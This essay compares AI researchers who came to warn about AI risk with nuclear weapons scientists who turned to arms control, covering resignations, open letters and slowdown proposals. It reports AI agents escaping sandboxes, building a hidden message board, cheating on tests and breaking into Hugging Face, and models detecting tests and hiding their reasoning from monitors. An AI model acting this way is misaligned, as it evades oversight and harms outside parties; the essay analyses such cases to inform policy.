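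Hinton already feared the misuse of AI in 2015, so his values seem to have changed less than his estimate of how much time was left. Similarly, Germany's surrender in 1945 changed the facts the Chicago scientists were reasoning from. Hinton also said he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and Hans Bethe said the same about the hydrogen bomb.

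Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted responsibly. He was 75 and ready to retire, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. Retirement explains when he felt free to speak, but he said he had changed his mind in the months before he left.

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had less to give up because he did not depend on an AI company for his living. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within years or decades. He attributed the change to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November and which handled language much sooner than he had expected. That August he wrote on his blog that it is painful for a researcher to accept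 that his life's work might do great harm. That pain may be one reason people with the same information avoid the same conclusion.

Hinton and Bengio have called for stronger measures over time. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton did not sign it, but in May both men signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton has since urged governments to make companies spend much more of their computing power on safety, perhaps a third. Bengio founded a non-profit laboratory in 2025 to develop AI that has no goals of its own. That October both signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

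Hinton and Bengio changed their minds largely because of products that anyone could try. Neither needed secret information, whereas Taylor had to go to the Pentagon to learn the size of the arsenal.

### Worried before they joined

Many people in AI already believed it was dangerous when they took the job. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen recalled meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 50 percent. When he asked why they worked there, they answered, "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car." Nielsen called this an unusually stark version of a conversation he had had several times. New evidence of danger is unlikely to convert someone who already expects a catastrophe and goes to work anyway, though that person could still decide to act differently.

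Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of rapid AI progress in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI to work on forecasting and governance. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times, and made up most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the threat after a public outcry, and he kept the shares. His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he was sincere. But he had not designed models, and he had feared the technology before he joined, so he does not fit the definition of a convert.

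In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation, and to stop using agreements that forbid criticism. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. The signers did not ask for limits on building AI, so signing the letter was not a conversion either. Some of them were working for AI companies two years later. Neel Nanda, who was at Google DeepMind when he signed, was still at Google, and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI, was at its rival Anthropic.

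Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying that the world was in peril. PC Gamer reported that he planned to study poetry, move back to Britain and become "invisible for a period of time". It also joked that his stock might have just vested, but what he gave up by leaving is undocumented. Sharma had worked on safety all along and did not use his departure to campaign for particular limits. His case is closer to Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos in 1944, after which Rotblat returned to other work, than to Rotblat's campaigning against nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

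Jacob Coxon comes much closer to the definition. He spent about three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. On September 8, 2026, he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views.

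Coxon cited the difficulty of monitoring AI models and the pressure of competition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said it had become "just a daily fact" of the work that models can detect when someone is testing them. This makes them harder to monitor, because a model may behave well only during the test. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead, so he had come to distrust his colleagues' use of the race argument. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

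It is less clear when he began to worry. In July he had signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development, so he was worried at least six weeks before he resigned. He may have been worried for years, in which case his conduct changed in September more than his beliefs did.

He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. No figure for them is public, but they would probably have been valuable, since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reported that most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. But he kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford on November 9 he called them "blood money" and, when asked about keeping them, said he liked money. People mocked him online, and within days he promised to give everything the shares earned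 to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He had not yet named the organisations.

He also joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters and said the company should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human help. By then he had concluded that only political action would slow the companies down.

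Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at over 10 percent within a decade. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Both men worked at Anthropic and had similar information and fears, so these can't explain why only Coxon left. Their jobs may be part of the reason, since Coxon was making models more capable while Hubinger was trying to make them safe.

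Others left before Coxon. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety at the leading AI companies since 2023. In the October 2026 newsletter *AI #192*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed Wall Street Journal coverage of OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers. The firings alone don't show that anyone's views changed.

### Asking for a slowdown while building

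The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed it by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Nuclear scientists who wanted a test ban asked for more, because they wanted governments to agree on a limit.

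*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list, made when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. These figures don't show what share of AI developers wanted the tools, because the signatories included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, and a company such as Google employs many people who don't work on AI. A letter also attracts people who agree with it, as Leo Szilard's petition did in 1945, and nobody seems to have run a poll like the one at Chicago.

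The signatories were more remarkable for their seniority than their number. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Oppenheimer, by contrast, discouraged a petition at Los Alamos in 1945, when he was its director.

Seventy people added comments, and a few described what had surprised them. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he instructed the company's model, Claude, and let it run the experiments. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI systems could do, said the recent pace still shocked him. These comments are useful because people wrote them at the time, but someone can be surprised by progress without changing their mind about whether to limit it.

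The signatories also disagreed about how much restraint they wanted. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good if governments handled it carelessly, but he signed because he preferred planning to panicking. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. So at least some of the 1,200 signatories were not asking for any limit in 2026.

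Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further that September. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were mandatory safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

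His essay describes two realisations, three years apart. In mid-2023 an experiment convinced him that his team could train models to reason at length before answering. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes. He spent the next three years helping to build such machines. By 2026 internal results had convinced him that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, while one of his main safety methods was becoming less reliable.

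That method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI tried not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training would not teach the model to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reported three problems with this method. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and trainers do have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything out.

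Some earlier evidence suggests that he took the problem seriously. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the main reason was to protect the reasoning from pressure to make it look good, and a secondary reason was to stop competitors from copying the model.

Pachocki still argues that OpenAI should build, because people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend them against dangerous AI, and because OpenAI can influence what happens only if it stays at the frontier. The second reason is close to the race argument. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the day Pachocki published his essay, OpenAI announced that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days' work for every day a person worked.

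Six days later, Amodei (2026) published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said two things had convinced him over the previous few months. The first was that AI was helping to build better AI, which had sped up progress sharply since about the summer. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

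He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

Amodei changed his position on timing. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the extra time well. He compared studying the dangers of advanced AI in the models of that time to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argued that today's models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

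But in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei said he had worked on AI's risks since 2016 and had faced the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He decided that AI's danger would depend largely on how carefully people built it, and that a careful company could push others to improve. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted laws that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He had already been asking for regulation in 2023, so this was a change in how much restraint he wanted rather than a conversion.

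Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on Anthropic's own judgment, and the company has strong financial reasons not to conclude that safe AI is impossible. Rotblat's condition for stopping depended on whether Germany was building a bomb, which was not up to him.

### Advice from within, or positioning?

Bethe worked on the hydrogen bomb and then argued for a test ban, and Richard Garwin criticised missile defence while he consulted for Los Alamos. Amodei and Pachocki can make the same case for staying. They see new models before the public does and have access to officials. If they resigned, less worried people might replace them. Their proposals also contain technical detail that outsiders would struggle to supply. For example, according to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how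 well its models predict text after pre-training and proposed that companies use this measure to track the pace of progress.

Amodei and Pachocki are less independent than Bethe and Garwin were. Bethe worked for a university and Garwin for IBM, and neither grew richer when the government bought more weapons. Amodei runs the company he wants to slow down, and Pachocki directs research at OpenAI. Andrei Sakharov is a better match, because between 1957 and 1963 he urged his government to limit testing while his own group prepared the next bomb. But Sakharov could only appeal to Khrushchev, whereas Amodei can order a slowdown at Anthropic, though not at OpenAI.

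Critics suspect the warnings are good for business. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up. A warning that a product could take over the internet also suggests the product is extremely powerful. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic had already confidentially filed draft paperwork for a public share offering when Amodei's first essay appeared.

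Marketing is a weak explanation for Amodei's beliefs, since he was working on AI's risks ten years before the share sale. It may better explain his choice of remedy. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". An agreement that slowed everyone equally would keep the leading companies ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it couldn't catch up during a slowdown. That could be sensible policy, but it would also protect Anthropic from competitors.

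The companies' private actions are better evidence than their essays. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Pachocki's essay, however, supported enforcement by outside auditors. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. In *AI #191*, Thezvi called it similar to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. He is a persistent critic, though he thought Amodei's later response was better than Anthropic's first one.

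Mowshowitz's deeper objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), is that Anthropic's strategy requires it to race. Anthropic stays near the front so that others will copy its safety practices, but this also pushes them to build faster. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but "also accelerates the field", and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. If so, Anthropic could fall back a little and keep some of its influence, which weakens its case for staying in front.

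The strongest evidence of sincerity would be a company slowing down, to its own disadvantage, while its rivals did not. Letting in outside evaluators is useful but doesn't by itself slow development. OpenAI did pause parts of its development after the Hugging Face attack, so the companies have taken some action as well as writing essays. But a company has commercial reasons to stop its own agents from attacking other people's computers, whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction.

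### Developers who disagree

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He saw the same language models as they did in 2023 but did not change his mind. He led AI research at Meta until he left to start his own company. LeCun has long argued that language models lack a working understanding of the physical world and cannot plan properly, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He also thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, people assume it does because evolution gave humans that desire, but engineers can give machines different goals. He expects AI to become safe as aircraft did, through many improvements to real designs.

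His first argument has become harder to defend. In September 2026, for example, Axios reported OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. LeCun could reply that mathematics is not the physical world. Such results don't affect his second argument, but AI agents could do great harm without wanting to dominate anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to do well on a test.

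Hinton's reasons for changing his mind would do little to persuade someone who shared LeCun's views. Hinton had expected superhuman AI and was surprised by how soon it might come. LeCun did not think language models were leading to superhuman AI, so their rapid improvement did not undermine his reasons for doing his work.

In a 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that companies should release their AI models for anyone to use and modify, so that more people could find flaws and a few companies would not hold all the power. He thought large institutions with more computing power could keep small groups of wrongdoers in check. Open release also suited Meta, which did not make its money by selling access to models. But in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

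Others reject a slowdown because they do not trust rivals to join it. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Some who signed the July letter had the same worry. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors kept advancing.

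## Do the conditions that turned weapons scientists exist in AI companies?

AI developers can learn more about the dangers of their work than most bomb designers could, and they can change jobs more easily. But it is hard to name any news that would end the race for them, as the news about Germany did for Joseph Rotblat. The table gives an assessment of each condition as of late 2026.

| Condition | Weapons scientists it seems to have affected | AI developers |
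|---|---|---|
| News that the rival is not racing | Rotblat, Alibek | Absent |
| Seeing the harm, or the whole programme | Sakharov, Taylor, Kistiakowsky | Partly present |
| Finding that one has no say over use | Sakharov | Partly present |
| Being able to afford to speak | Bethe, Garwin, Parnas | Partly present |
| Somewhere to go | Rotblat, Bethe | Present |
| Many colleagues with the same doubts | Chicago scientists in 1945 | Unknown |

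### A race against several rivals

AI companies say they are racing China and each other. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation devised in 1950. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. The United States fears that China will win the race, and its government estimates that the best Chinese models are about nine months behind. China regards American controls on chip exports as an attempt to keep it behind. American companies also fear losing ground to one another.

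The German bomb programme was secret, and Rotblat could leave the Manhattan Project when it turned out to be small. AI developers don't expect to make a similar discovery about OpenAI or its Chinese competitors, because anyone can use their models. Even if China stopped developing AI, Anthropic would still be competing with OpenAI.

A verified agreement to slow down could end the race argument, and the staff who signed the July 2026 letter wanted the tools needed for one. Experts told Fortune that no company can credibly slow down alone and that the companies want neutral rules that bind everyone at once (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* points out that compliance would be difficult to check, because a company that refrains from some kind of AI work has almost no physical evidence of it, whereas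 nuclear material gives off radiation. Inspectors could probably find big data centres, which use a lot of electricity, more easily than they could tell what the computers inside were doing.

Some people accept that there is a rival but doubt that racing is wise. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors warned that treating AI like the Manhattan Project could backfire (Nolan 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). Developers might also stop believing that racing is worthwhile if they learned that the winner could not control the AI it built, because winning would then protect nobody. The events of July 2026 gave them some evidence of this.

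### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. The AI agents could use one shared service, Artifactory, to install software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note on Artifactory on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file, agents went on to use the service as a message board, and by May 26 one had used it to reach the internet.

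An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the message board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Engineers rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the message board, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the problem did not realise the board existed. By July 8 the agents had made a new one, and within days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on July 20.

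A few employees saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack, when outsiders could have seen nothing. But they knew only part of what was happening, and the victim understood it sooner than OpenAI's leaders did. Theodore Taylor learned about the American arsenal by moving to an office that dealt with all of it. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have had a similar overview, even though the company's account mentions no rule that kept the teams apart.

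OpenAI then let in three outsiders, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to a copy of their statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours. The agents' written reasoning included concerns that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and the most common reason it contained for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says its scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents'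 scores.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, and nearly all their data came from a single week. They could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or its own inquiry were adequate. Even so, a detailed account of the attack was public within seven weeks, whereas the 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb stayed secret for 25 years.

### Does an accident teach what a weapons test taught?

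A successful nuclear test tended to reassure its designers because it confirmed their predictions. The July attack is more like the Soviet test of November 1955, when the shock wave was stronger than anyone had predicted and two people died. Both events surprised the people running the test, and surprises like these are more likely to raise doubts.

But Andrei Sakharov could estimate how many people each megaton would harm, and no one can do a similar calculation for AI. The attack killed nobody. It is good evidence that some agents will break into another company's computers to pass a test, but much weaker evidence about the chance that a future model will permanently escape human control.

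Developers can also interpret the causes differently. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. One engineer might conclude that OpenAI needs solvable tasks and stronger sandboxes, while another might conclude that training gives models unintended habits and that a more capable model would hide them better. The first engineer's objection is technical, so better technology could remove it, as it did for some opponents of the hydrogen bomb in 1951. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" while preparing to release a new model, Astra.

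The news may have mattered most to people who thought their own company was the careful one. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wanted independent researchers to investigate the worst. Someone who joined Anthropic because he trusted it to be safer than its rivals now has some evidence against his reason for joining. He could still argue that every company has accidents and that Anthropic handles them better.

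### Who can stop a model

Sakharov learned from Marshal Nedelin and Nikita Khrushchev that scientists had no say over the bombs they built, but AI employees have had some say over their companies' work. Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* recalls that in 2018 Google workers got the company to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to help with drone targeting and surveillance. Nothing comparable happened at Los Alamos or Arzamas-16. The on-call staff at OpenAI also appear to have had the power to stop the evaluation on June 27, though they chose not to.

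Executives make the larger decisions. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Employees who had joined because of the promise could only argue or leave. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic a few months after the change, so it cannot have been what turned him.

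The companies did pause some work later in the year. After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training its latest models. So a company can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. But executives ordered these pauses after something had gone wrong, and pausing for a few weeks to fix a security problem is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a generation of models.

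The US government can also restrict AI models. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay and restrict another. Anthropic has proposed a law that would limit this power. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. Federal judges in Washington would decide. The government might have struggled to show that the agents in July posed a risk on that scale.

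AI developers therefore have more influence than Sakharov had, and may take longer to conclude that they have none. This could make them less likely to become advocates for controls, since Sakharov took his case to the public partly because he lacked power.

### What it costs to speak

OpenAI no longer threatens to take back vested shares from departing critics, as it did with Daniel Kokotajlo, but staff who leave any AI company may still lose their unvested shares. Those shares are worth more than most weapons scientists ever stood to lose, though many AI researchers are already rich enough to live without them.

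Employees seem fairly safe giving general warnings, at least at Anthropic. After Coxon resigned, several of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes one of them, Drake Thomas, who wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Nobody had offered him that trade, so the remark is weak evidence of what he would give up, but it does show that he felt able to say this while working there.

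Objecting to a particular product may be riskier. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that colleagues still at the company will decide for themselves why the person was fired. The dispute over James Doyle's dismissal from Los Alamos was equally hard to settle.

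Trade secrecy is milder than state secrecy. Vil Mirzayanov was jailed for publishing information about Russian chemical weapons. An AI company employee who talks to a reporter mainly risks being sued and losing his job and shares, although stealing trade secrets can be a crime. American law also lets employees disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected legal violation. But building a dangerous model may not be illegal, and most American whistleblower protections for private-sector employees cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing.

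California has tried to fill this gap. Its 2025 law, SB 53, protects some employees who report a violation of SB 53 or warn of a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group who qualify. The law now protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. The team that saw the message board in May might have, but its members would have needed good reason to think that the danger was on that scale or that OpenAI had violated SB 53.

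The European Union's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. This protection also requires a breach, but the act obliges makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee might be able to report a company that ignored such a risk.

Congress has not passed a law of its own. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with five senators from both parties. It would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger even if nothing illegal has happened. His office says restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements deter AI workers from going to the government. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September he tried to pass his own bill by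 unanimous consent. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, but it offers no reward, so it would do little for someone who resigns in protest and gives up unvested shares.

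Outsiders may get more information by demanding it. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the attack. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects the party plans to investigate. Employees take less risk when they have to testify than when they volunteer.

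### Somewhere to go, and reasons to stay

An AI researcher with doubts can move to a government safety institute, a non-profit or a rival company. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a post he has since left. David Krueger, who used to work at DeepMind, is a professor and runs Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI. These jobs let critics keep using their skills, as Hans Bethe's professorship did, whereas Robert Aldridge had nothing comparable waiting when he left Lockheed.

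A researcher can move to a rival company and keep doing the same work. Coxon, for example, trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before he resigned. Having several companies to choose from may even delay a conversion, because a worried researcher can try a more careful employer before questioning the work itself.

AI companies also employ people to work on safety. These people may end up helping the system they criticise, as Benjamin Wilson says Cold War arms-control experts did. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, applies Wilson's history to today's warnings about technology and highlights what Wilson calls the "doctrine of development without deployment", which kept research on new weapons going.

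The doctrine is a worse compromise for AI than it was for missile defence because an AI model, unlike an interceptor, can do damage without being deployed. The model that did most of the damage in July was for internal research only, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

The July letter is hard to classify as dissent because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "very important" and said the company had contributed to its wording, according to a reporter's notes in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. His public support is an improvement on the treatment of Leo Szilard's petition, which stayed classified until 1961, but it makes it harder to tell what the staff would have asked for without him.

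Safety staff would have real influence if they could stop a training run over the objections of the people who wanted it. There is little public evidence on whether they can. The failure at OpenAI in May and June looks more like a warning that never reached the right people than like suppressed dissent, and better reporting within the company could fix that. But if safety staff only make the next model safe enough to train, they also remove a reason to stop. Critics made a similar complaint about York and Kistiakowsky.

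### How many developers have doubts

Public statements are weak evidence of what the average developer believes, because people with alarming estimates have more reason to post them. Irving, for example, put the chance that everyone dies because of superintelligence at about 50 percent.

The largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected responses in late 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so those who feared disaster did not always want to slow down.

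Only 15 percent of the people contacted responded. The true share who would give a 10 percent chance or more could be as low as 6 percent if none of the others would have done so, or as high as 93 percent if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the estimate depends heavily on the respondents being typical. The survey is also three years old, and it covered researchers in general rather than the staff of the leading companies. A secret ballot inside those companies, like the one Farrington Daniels held at Chicago in July 1945, would be much more useful.

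### Objections to the comparison

Bomb designers had to justify their work by what the bomb would prevent, but AI developers can also point to uses in medicine, science and everyday life. If a new fact undermines one of their reasons, they still have others. This is probably the most important difference, since many weapons scientists became arms-control advocates when they lost their main reason for the work. An AI developer can still oppose one kind of AI, as Sakharov opposed one kind of test. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, with penalties modelled on those for developing nuclear weapons without permission. The bill would pause other AI development only until a federal agency had written rules.

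Private companies are building AI, whereas the US government started and ran the Manhattan Project. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* adds that the wartime scientists were trying to end a war that was killing millions, while nothing similar forces AI companies to hurry. The column goes too far when it says that all of AI's inventors and leaders admit it may cause physical disaster. Yann LeCun, for one, expects AI to become safe. But without a war, AI companies do have a weaker excuse for haste.

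In *AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project*, a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, the historian Adam Tooze says the main figures in AI today are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. He also notes that much of the $5.5 trillion the United States spent on the nuclear arms race went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed. So profit mattered in the nuclear case too, although the bomb designers seldom got rich from it.

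AI has also not caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. Developers can reasonably doubt forecasts of one, while nobody could doubt that a city had been destroyed. But most of the people who took up bomb design after Hiroshima did not become arms-control advocates, even though they knew what the bomb had done. They may be the better comparison, because many AI developers also joined the field knowing what its critics fear.

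People who want to build AI faster also compare it to the Manhattan Project. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina discuss calls for a crash programme on the wartime model. The Trump White House has linked its own AI initiative to the project.

### Posner and Torenberg

Michael Posner, who directs a centre for business and human rights at New York University, accepts the parallel in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (2026). He writes that the Manhattan Project's scientists had deep concerns almost from the outset but felt powerless to act on them, and that AI developers are now raising similar alarms. His account of the Manhattan Project fits Chicago in 1945 better than Los Alamos, where most people put off the argument until the bomb had worked. AI developers have spoken up more openly than either group, and some of them run the companies. *Those Who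 Build the Doomsday Machines*, published by Common Dreams, draws a different lesson from the same history, that scientists have considerable influence and are therefore responsible for how they use it.

Erik Torenberg works at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) rejects the usual lesson of Oppenheimer's guilt. He recalls the scene in the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* in which President Truman tells Oppenheimer that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. He then imagines that a private company called McBombalds had the bomb in 1945. Its board offers Truman a demonstration and a weapon with a switch that disarms it over cities, but keeps a fully working arsenal for itself.

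He thinks Anthropic behaved in much the same way when it was reluctant to give the US government the access it wanted. In his view, the choice is now whom to trust with such weapons, no longer whether to build them, and anyone who objects to trusting the government must explain why somebody else deserves the power.

This is a good argument against letting a company dictate to an elected government. James Franck's committee also asked for a demonstration in 1945, but it had no power to require one. The argument is weaker against developers who want limits, because the decision to build systems more powerful than today's is still open, as the decision to build the hydrogen bomb was in October 1949. Torenberg also assumes that whoever holds the weapon controls it. He published the essay in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.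 If developers cannot control a model, handing it to the Pentagon does not solve the problem.

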